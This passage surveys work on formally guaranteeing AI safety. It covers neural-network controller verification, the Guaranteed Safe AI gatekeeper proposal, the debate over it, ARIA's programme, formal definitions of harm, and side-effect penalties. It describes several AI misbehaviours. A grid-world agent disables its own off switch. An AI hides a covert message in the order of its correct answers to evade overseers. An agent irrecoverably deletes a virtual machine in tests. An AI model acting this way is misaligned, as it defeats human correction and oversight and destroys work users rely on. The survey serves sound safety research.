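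Some of the problems are now easy. All four tools proved that a car with a learned cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down, and none took much more than three seconds. But the proofs cover only those five seconds, and Teuber and colleagues objected that the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip.

Other problems are much harder. To prove that a small drone reaches its target height and stays there, one tool split the starting states into 1,024 regions and took 58 minutes, while another needed 33 seconds. No tool solved a docking problem in which a spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from its target. Only one tool had any success at proving that a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It had to shrink each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original size, which left less than 3% of the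 starting states.

The competition includes a version of the climb-or-descend system in which the outcome can depend on the pilot. In one encounter, where the ownship is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved the system safe when the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a collision when the pilot always picks the worst. The networks are the same in both cases, so no property of the networks alone could distinguish the safe case from the unsafe one.

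The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The docking controller has about 68,000 weights. In their work on emergency braking, Seshia and his colleagues used perception networks with up to 60 million weights.

Tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop their errors build up. If a tool calculates that the toy network's output lies between −1 and 2, it has to work out what every output in that range could lead to, including outputs that never occur, and feed the results into the next step. In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft behave well, but one tool's estimate of the spacecraft's possible positions grows too large to be useful.

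Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, wrote that the best tools "do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications". Their own tool, CLIPPER, produced results for 10 of 12 test cases from the 2025 competition, which were simplified so that time advances in steps. It failed on the drone and the docking problem.

They also tried CLIPPER on a car that has to brake for a stopped obstacle using camera images. Other researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, but had not determined whether the car always stops in time for 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 undecided, more than a quarter of the total. The experiments took 120 hours of GPU time. Most of the cells CLIPPER settled apparently required no analysis of the network, because drag would slow the car enough even if the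 network never applied the brakes.

The camera in this problem is a neural network that generates an image from the distance to the obstacle and four small random numbers. This gives the verifier an exact description of what the camera produces, so nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like. But a proof about the braking system then assumes that a real camera, in rain or at dusk, would produce one of those images. Somebody would have to check this assumption against real photographs.

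## Specifying acceptable outcomes with a model of the world

The simulated camera in the braking problem is a mathematical description of one small part of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the fullest attempt so far to specify effects directly, proposes that any AI system in a safety-critical role should come with such a description of everything outside the system that affects its safety. Seshia is one of the paper's 17 authors, and the proposal extends his approach, which starts from the whole system, to far more ambitious uses.

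What they call a guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that other people can check, that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

"Specification" has its wide sense here. In Jackson and Zave's terms, a safety specification is a requirement, *R*, because it can refer to things the machine never detects. The world model supplies the domain assumptions, *W*.

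Their main point is that without a world model, a verifier can relate a system's inputs to its outputs but not to the outcomes. To verify that the thermostat keeps the room warm, for instance, the verifier would need a description of the heater, the walls and the window.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. It proposes an action, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. This avoids having to prove anything about billions of weights, but any guarantee then depends on the verifier's model of the world.

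### The guarantee as a probability

The paper's appendix defines the parts as mathematical functions. A policy, π, takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. A world model, *m*, takes the current state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier calculates or estimates that number.

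The definition leaves open what the number means. One natural choice is to let ψ(π, *m*) be the highest probability of an unacceptable outcome that the model permits under that policy. The guarantee is then

ψ(π, *m*) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk that people have agreed to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle this limit through collective deliberation.

The model gives a set of distributions rather than one because engineers sometimes know the odds of an event (Bayesian uncertainty) and sometimes know only what could happen (Knightian uncertainty). Suppose a heater fails to start on one night in a thousand, and the owner will accept a 1% chance of at least one cold night in the next ten. Nobody knows how often visitors leave the window open, so the model must include the possibility that it is open tonight and the room is certain to get cold. The highest probability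 of a cold night across the set is then 1, and there is no guarantee. If the owner locks the window so that the heater is the only remaining risk, the probability is 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 1%, and the guarantee holds.

A specification in this scheme can't be open-ended, like "make as much profit as possible". Dalrymple and colleagues wanted specifications that can be completely satisfied, so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing once it has met them.

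### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues graded kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. To make the grades easier to compare, this table uses examples about a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The robot comes from Delgrange (2026), *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, but the examples are new.

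| Level | World model | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The robot trained in a building without forklifts |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts the next few seconds of video |
| 2 | A learned set of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | The set gives reasonable weight to the engineers' own account of forklift traffic |
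| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers check every assumption about speeds and turning circles |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics | The model's stopping distances cover everything that friction and weight allow |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The software never commands a speed above one metre per second |

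Delgrange's example shows why a learned model can be dangerous. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the training data included none of the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange suggests that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. This is a research agenda, not a working system. Delgrange judges that current methods for verifying a system as it learns either need an accurate initial model, need exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or fail in large domains.

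Engineers can write the model by hand for a controlled environment, as they have for some aircraft and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this accurately for human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. They would have AI systems help with those models, for example by writing them as programs that people can read. The model would list a range of possible human behaviours rather than predict exactly what each person will do, and the verifier would check them all.

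Level 4 is much harder than it may sound. Even with a perfect model of physics, no one could tell whether a molecule is poisonous without also knowing facts about human cells.

Level 5 is the safest because it assumes nothing about the world, but that also means it can guarantee very little about the world. The speed command in the table is interface behaviour, but whether the robot hits anybody depends on the floor, the brakes and the people, so no proof could rule out a collision in every possible world. Level 5 therefore has the same limit as a specification without a world model, and anyone who wants a guarantee about effects has to settle for a lower level. Dalrymple and colleagues allowed for this by letting one system mix levels, with a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it.

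### Levels of safety specification

The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7.

| Level | Safety specification | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot is only meant to deliver packages |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuition | A panel watches the robot and decides whether it looks safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | "Don't endanger anyone" |
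| 3 | Handwritten formulas for a few properties that are easy to formalise | The robot stays at least half a metre from every moving object |
| 4 | A logical formula with neural networks for some of its terms | The robot never touches a person, and a network decides what counts as a person |
| 5 | A formula that AI assembles from parts that people have audited | Separate rules for corridors, lifts and loading bays |
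| 6 | Handwritten formulas for broad properties | The robot never harms anyone |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | No example exists |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for instance to keep a drone inside a safe region. No formula defines a pedestrian, so level 4 specifications rely on a neural network to recognise people, and any proof then depends on whether the network does so correctly. A level 6 specification would need a formal definition of harm.

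A common shortcut is to specify a proxy for safety, such as distance from moving objects. Dalrymple and colleagues warned that a proxy which tracks safety well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The robot could satisfy the distance rule by blocking a fire exit, since the rule covers only moving objects. A system that is better at finding such solutions needs a more accurate specification.

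They also considered a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Advice can do harm in so many ways that a specification of the effect would need an extremely detailed world model. The alternative is to specify internal behaviour by requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network, which is also difficult.

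Verifiers are rated on a separate scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests near the bottom. Dalrymple and colleagues thought that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much it has not yet covered. At level 9 it gives a firm upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 people can also read the proof. But even a level 10 proof that the shortcut is safe would give little assurance if the model of the world left out forklifts.

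### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that any world model will sometimes be wrong, and a footnote gives a simple way to allow for it. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows the system meets its specification for *n* steps if the model is right. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

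(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. A system that makes one decision a second, as the aircraft networks do, reaches 1,000 decisions in less than 17 minutes. For 99% confidence over the same period, the chance of an error at each step would have to be about one in 100,000. With an error rate of one in a thousand, confidence stays above 99% for only ten steps.

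The 0.37 is a lower bound. The system's chance of causing an accident may be less than 63%, because many errors in a model are harmless. If the model is wrong about the colour of a forklift, for example, the robot will still avoid it.

The formula also assumes that the limit of 0.001 applies at every step, whatever happened at earlier steps. Without that assumption, the bound can be much worse. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of day, and each makes the model wrong at a different one of the 1,000 steps, the chance of an error at any given step is still only 0.001, but the model is certain to be wrong once a day. Real errors can also come in clusters. If a wet floor makes the model wrong all afternoon, but the model is right for the rest of the month, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is higher than 0.37.

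One response is to verify less at a time. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, recommended using two controllers. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could still rescue it. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at two metres per second, can stop within one metre and makes a decision every tenth of a second. It covers 40 centimetres in two decisions, so the capable controller can safely keep control for two more decisions if a stationary obstacle is at least 1.4 metres ahead. If the obstacle is closer, the backup controller brakes.

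Each check starts from fresh measurements, so the model only has to predict the next moment correctly, which is far easier than predicting the next quarter of an hour. The shorter horizon makes ε smaller, but a robot that makes 1,000 checks still has 1,000 chances to be wrong, and the same formula applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also compare the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, and switch to a backup if the two differ. This should detect a wet floor once the robot begins to slide, but it won't help much if the first sign of trouble is a forklift coming round a corner.

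### Has the problem only moved?

Much of Ammann's response deals with objections from Andrew Dickson, who doubted that anyone could obtain strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson argued that any proofs would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". For example, engineers had verified that the software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars was free of certain bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself and had not ruled out a software failure caused by a faulty transistor. He also thought that a useful model would need far more data about the initial state of the world than anyone could collect.

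Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 12 or 49, and that may be precise enough for the specification. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen and usually some things that can't. A verifier using one may therefore reject a safe action because of something that would never occur.

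This is a good answer where a physical limit supports the bound. A fuse limits the power an electric heater can draw, so an engineer can be confident about the most heat it will give off without measuring every draught in the room. Where there is no such limit, someone has to estimate the bound from experience, and Dickson's doubt applies again.

Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson said he would find the claims much more reasonable if they were only about rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann said that the approach doesn't promise complete safety and that there are useful options between certainty and a mere estimate, such as a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. But that 1% is relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, compared with fewer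 than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. This strongly supports using models, but engineers did not prove that any of the bridges would stand, so it supports estimates at least as well as guarantees.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, objected more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that advocates of world models "haven't actually solved the problem", because they still have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

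Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They argued that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Moving the problem is worthwhile if more people can then see it and object, as a pilot might have objected to the assumption about the A320's landing gear. A threat model can also make assumptions explicit, and it takes less work to produce. A formal model is more useful when the assumptions have too many consequences for anybody to work out unaided. For example, Bak and Tran found collisions by searching backwards that a threat model would probably not have listed.

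Dalrymple and colleagues also replied, less convincingly, that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate enough world models must be possible. But an AI system needs only one plan that works, and its knowledge of the world may be hard to extract from its weights, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might approve, using a model that people can audit.

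Ammann's response did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds either, who commented beneath it that the approach was "vaporware" and complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible, but about near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds also called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The complaint about domains is harder to answer than the one about monitoring, which seems wrong because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring is how an operator finds out that it isn't.

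### Which domains the arguments cover

Dickson said that nobody should expect a chatbot with a proof that it will never misinform. Ammann agrees, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She thinks the approach best suits domains that scientists understand well and in which small differences don't quickly grow into large ones. She excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out over a large population. Her examples of good uses are electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research and development.

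The original paper's examples go well beyond this. One is translating a program from one language to another, where the world model need only describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is an AI system that designs climate interventions and proves that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Ammann's own criteria support the code translator and count heavily against the climate project.

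DNA synthesis machines are the most disputed case. Hatfield-Dodds said that verifying that a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann argued that an overapproximation could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. She conceded that this would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the larger system she had in mind is beyond current capabilities. The check would also miss sequences that cause harm without a virus entering cells, such as one for making a toxin.

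Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper and of an earlier one that Hatfield-Dodds had criticised, gave a simpler answer. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine makes nothing else. This seems much more feasible, but it works by leaving the effect out of the proof. "The machine makes only sequences on the list" specifies interface behaviour, and "everything on the list is harmless" is a domain assumption that the board has to get right.

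People also read what AI systems produce, so even in a closed domain a system might hide a message in a correct answer. If it sorts ten patients by surname and all are called Smith, any of 3,628,800 orders satisfies the specification, so its choice of order could carry nearly 22 bits of information. Ammann's solution is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for a list of plain numbers, but it is hard to see how it could work for an essay or a business plan, which are closer to what most people ask AI systems for.

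Dickson's case is strongest where the outcome depends on human bodies and minds, and Ammann's is strongest where engineers built most of the environment. A power grid mostly fits Ammann's case. A supply chain falls in between, because its stocks and delivery times can be measured but its suppliers can change their minds.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme. It started in mid-2024 to show that a gatekeeper could make advanced AI useful in safety-critical industries, in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees for the programme.

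That November, ARIA cancelled a competition that would have given £18 million to a single organisation to train AI systems to do the modelling and proving. It moved the money to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire modelling and proving skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant.

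ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. Ammann, who took over the programme when Dalrymple became an adviser, explains on its page that the original plan had assumed developers might not openly release the riskiest AI systems. That would have left room for gatekeepers as a safer way to offer them, but developers released such systems anyway. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the programme's initial focus.

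The thesis still aims to specify effects. One kind of specification it describes limits the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For instance, if a power grid has a 2% chance of a blackout when left alone, a controller might have to show that its plan would not raise that chance. The toolkit is supposed to handle such specifications for systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theorists' main output will be a dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing them.

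Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the world model can be much smaller. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and water systems. These connections now often run over the internet instead of dedicated wires. The model would have to describe what an attacker can send, but not the weather or the demand for electricity. The guarantee would also be narrower. A proof that only authorised messages get through the firewall doesn't show that the power will stay on, because an authorised message can still be a mistake.

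This is close to the one use of formal verification that Hatfield-Dodds had welcomed, having AI help write verified software. But Hatfield-Dodds had added that better software security is "not really an AI safety agenda". Ammann disagrees, because secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile person or a rogue AI system could do. ARIA said it changed course because of the pace of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. It didn't report a failed attempt to build a world model of a power grid, so the change is not evidence that Dickson was right.

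### What has been demonstrated

The best evidence so far comes from verified software. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break into it. This result is more relevant than a proof alone because the attackers could look for false assumptions as well as bugs. However, they tested only the software's security, so the result does not show that the helicopter would avoid a hillside.

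The effort required used to limit such work to a few small systems. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Proofs now take far less effort with AI, as lean-zip and the 123 libraries show, but those proofs are about what programs do with their inputs. Ammann's letter acknowledges that it is still hard to get the specification and its assumptions right for a real system.

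ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams that join through Ammann's current call will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. These attacks should reveal more than the proofs alone, as the theft from KelpDAO suggests.

Work on physical systems is at a much earlier stage. One of the original teams, SAILS, is studying how AI could make supplies of medicines more reliable. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and begun developing tools with companies. ARIA's account of the project doesn't mention a deployed system with a guarantee about whether the medicines arrive. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027 and has yet to produce the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked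 for, of a useful guarantee about an outcome in the physical world.

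## Defining harm and side effects

Guaranteeing an outcome requires first specifying which outcomes are bad. This is fairly easy for medicines that arrive late, but much harder for a warehouse robot that must never harm anyone, because people disagree about what harm is. The European Commission's proposal for its AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and stakeholders asked for a definition. Philosophers had offered little help with this. Ben Bradley, for example, had dismissed the notion as a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

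Most formal attempts to define harm start from the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. A list of bad outcomes, such as death, would not be enough to identify harm, because a patient who dies after an operation may have been about to die anyway.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Here is what happens to 100 patients, if Treatment 2 is as likely to kill those who would have recovered untreated as those who would not:

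| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but Treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived without it. The harm that an action *a* causes, in context *x* and with outcome *y*, is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_*ā* = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)},

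where the sum runs over every possible outcome *y*\*. The default action, *ā*, is the alternative for comparison, and *Y*_*ā* is the outcome it would have had. *U* is how good the result is for the person affected. The "max" removes cases where the default would have been worse, so that good luck for one patient cannot cancel harm to another.

Let recovery be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies after Treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of recovering untreated, so *h* is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given Treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after Treatment 1 would certainly have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0.

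Expected benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed, which gives 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is their improvement over no treatment. A system that only maximises average recovery would therefore rank them equally. Richens and colleagues propose that it maximise *U* − λ*h* instead, where λ sets the extra weight on harm. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

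In a statistical model based on clinical trials of the drug aripiprazole, setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the dose with the largest average effect, giving up 2% of that effect reduced the expected harm by 90%.

Penalising risk is not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100, and finds a trade that would add a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the trade, however strong the penalty. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from ordinary market swings. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return.

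### What a trial cannot reveal

Nobody can measure the expected harm of 0.1 directly, because no patient can both take a treatment and go without it. A clinical trial of either treatment would find that 50% of patients recover without it and 80% recover with it. These rates are consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, because the 20 of every 100 treated patients who die might all have died without the treatment or might all have recovered. Narrowing the range requires knowing how the treatment works or what each patient died of.

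Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer an "interventionist" definition, which a trial can test. It counts a treatment as harmful if patients do worse on average with it than with the usual treatment. This is much easier to check, but it makes Treatments 1 and 2 equally good, whereas Richens and colleagues maintain that doctors consistently prefer Treatment 1.

A specification can use the counterfactual definition if its world model describes how each outcome comes about, not just how often it occurs. The calculated harm is then only as accurate as the model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system's expected harm using the system's own internal model, so if that model left out allergies, the expected harm would not include allergic reactions.

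### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the simple formula implies that Alice did not harm him, which is obviously wrong. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives another example of this problem, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

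Their definition uses a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. Every outcome *o* has a utility *u*(*o*) between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility, *d*, as a standard of comparison. An action *x* that led to outcome *o* harmed someone if:

- **H1.** *u*(*o*) < *d*.
- **H2.** For some alternative action *x*′ and outcome *o*′, doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′, and *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

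"Caused" has a technical meaning here. It is enough that *x*′ would have led to *o*′ with some other facts held as they actually were. Eve did not in fact rob Bob. With that fact held fixed, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't robbed him, so her theft caused the loss. As long as *d* is the utility of having the clubs, she harmed him.

Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by excluding the effect of Alice's theft on Eve from the calculation. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects to exclude.

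Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed can imply harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked. Under H1 and H2, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

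A better formula probably wouldn't settle this. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who takes $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from taking $2, and a bystander who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The same equations describe both cases, yet Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed Bob and the bystander did not harm the captive. Someone has to decide whether to assess harm from the act itself or from everything that followed from it.

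### Failing to help

If a diner doesn't tip a waiter, the waiter is worse off than he would have been with the tip, but whether the diner harmed him seems to depend on the country. Beckers and colleagues account for this with the default utility, *d*. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, *d* is the utility of getting a tip, so H1 holds. In much of Europe, *d* is the utility of not getting one, so the diner failed to help the waiter but did not harm him.

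Richens and colleagues would change the default action instead. But if the default is to follow the clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them does zero harm by definition, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the drug. Richens and colleagues answer that assessing the drug's harm requires a different default, no treatment.

Under a default utility, a failure to help can count as harm. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, not knowing that Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility *d* must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice also harmed Bob by not giving him a club. With default actions, Alice's default can be to keep her clubs and Eve's can be to leave Bob alone, so only Eve harms him. Default actions are therefore the better choice for a specification that covers several people or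 machines, though somebody still has to set each default.

### Choosing the baseline

The default can be usual practice instead of doing nothing, and this can give a very different answer. Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but suppose that Treatment 2 is the usual practice and a hospital switches to Treatment 1. Of every 100 patients, 20 will die under Treatment 1. If the treatments' effects are independent, Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those 20, so 16 patients will die who would have lived without the switch.

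Changing the baseline as practice changes can even lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics; 1/6 recover without side effects |

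At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would end up using the weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of patients would do better untreated.

The circle depends on counting the patients who do worse without considering how much worse they do. The formula with *U* includes the size of each loss, and with one fixed default it gives every treatment a single score, so the scores can't form a circle. The example is a good reason not to update the baseline automatically.

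The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer's model has two options, the fence and a worse crash. Bob's model adds a third, in which the car alerts him and he swerves to safety. Beckers and colleagues separate these views by defining strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have left Bob even worse off. The car harmed Bob in both models, but strictly harmed him only in his own.

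*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the harm penalty to a series of decisions, such as a course of medical care, and lets the designer choose whether to measure harm against a fixed reference action or a baseline policy.

### Penalising change without listing it

Applying any of these definitions requires knowing how good each outcome is for somebody. Nobody can list everything that people would mind a robot breaking as it carries a box across a room, and a frame condition protects only what is listed in it. Researchers therefore tried to penalise disruption in general.

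Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at every step. The penalty depends on how far the current state, *s*, is from a baseline state, *s*′. Their measure, relative reachability, is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *z* in the set of possible states, *S*, and *R*(*s*; *z*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is therefore the average loss of options.

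Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken, giving 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. If *R* is 1 for any state the robot can ever reach, breaking one vase makes 20 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes 30 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for one broken vase, so the robot has no incentive to spare the other.

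The researchers tested several baselines in tiny simulated worlds, grids of a few squares:

| Baseline | What the agent did with relative reachability |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, so that a customer could not eat it |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Rescued a vase from the belt for a reward, then put it back to break |
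| The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Behaved as intended in both worlds |

The agent put the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. An intact vase therefore counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent incurred a penalty at every step until it reversed the rescue. This did not happen in a version that penalised only irreversible losses. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that step solves the problem, because the agent is penalised for the rescue only once and gains nothing by reversing it.

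Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent extra goals, numbered *i*, that it never pursues. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

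Adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

*R* is now the reward for the real task, and Scale(*s*) is the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). Breaking a vase changes what the agent could achieve for any goal that involves vases. The extra goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough.

The full version of attainable utility preservation avoided the side effect in all five small simulated worlds where it was tested. An agent with no penalty for side effects pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. Relative reachability failed to prevent the agent from disabling the switch because it counts only lost options, and an agent that escapes being switched off loses none. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, but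 Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this can discourage improvements that people want.

Another weakness is that the agent in these worlds never finishes its task if λ is above 1, because finishing ends its chance of achieving any other goal. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer training methods, where a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove task success to zero in every run. A moment's inaction is also sometimes a bad baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

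### From grids to office software

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible outside grid worlds. A room with 100 breakable objects, for example, has more than 10^30 combinations of broken and intact objects. Some recent work still penalises side effects but measures them differently. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the moment's-inaction baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjust the penalty's weight as the agent's mistakes are discovered.

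Other researchers ask more directly whether anyone can undo the actions of agents that use software tools. In tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), for example, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine that nobody could restore. *POLAR* (2026) looks for another tool that would reverse or compensate for each tool call, and gives a score of 0 to calls with effects outside the system. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default asks for approval of those in R2 to R4.

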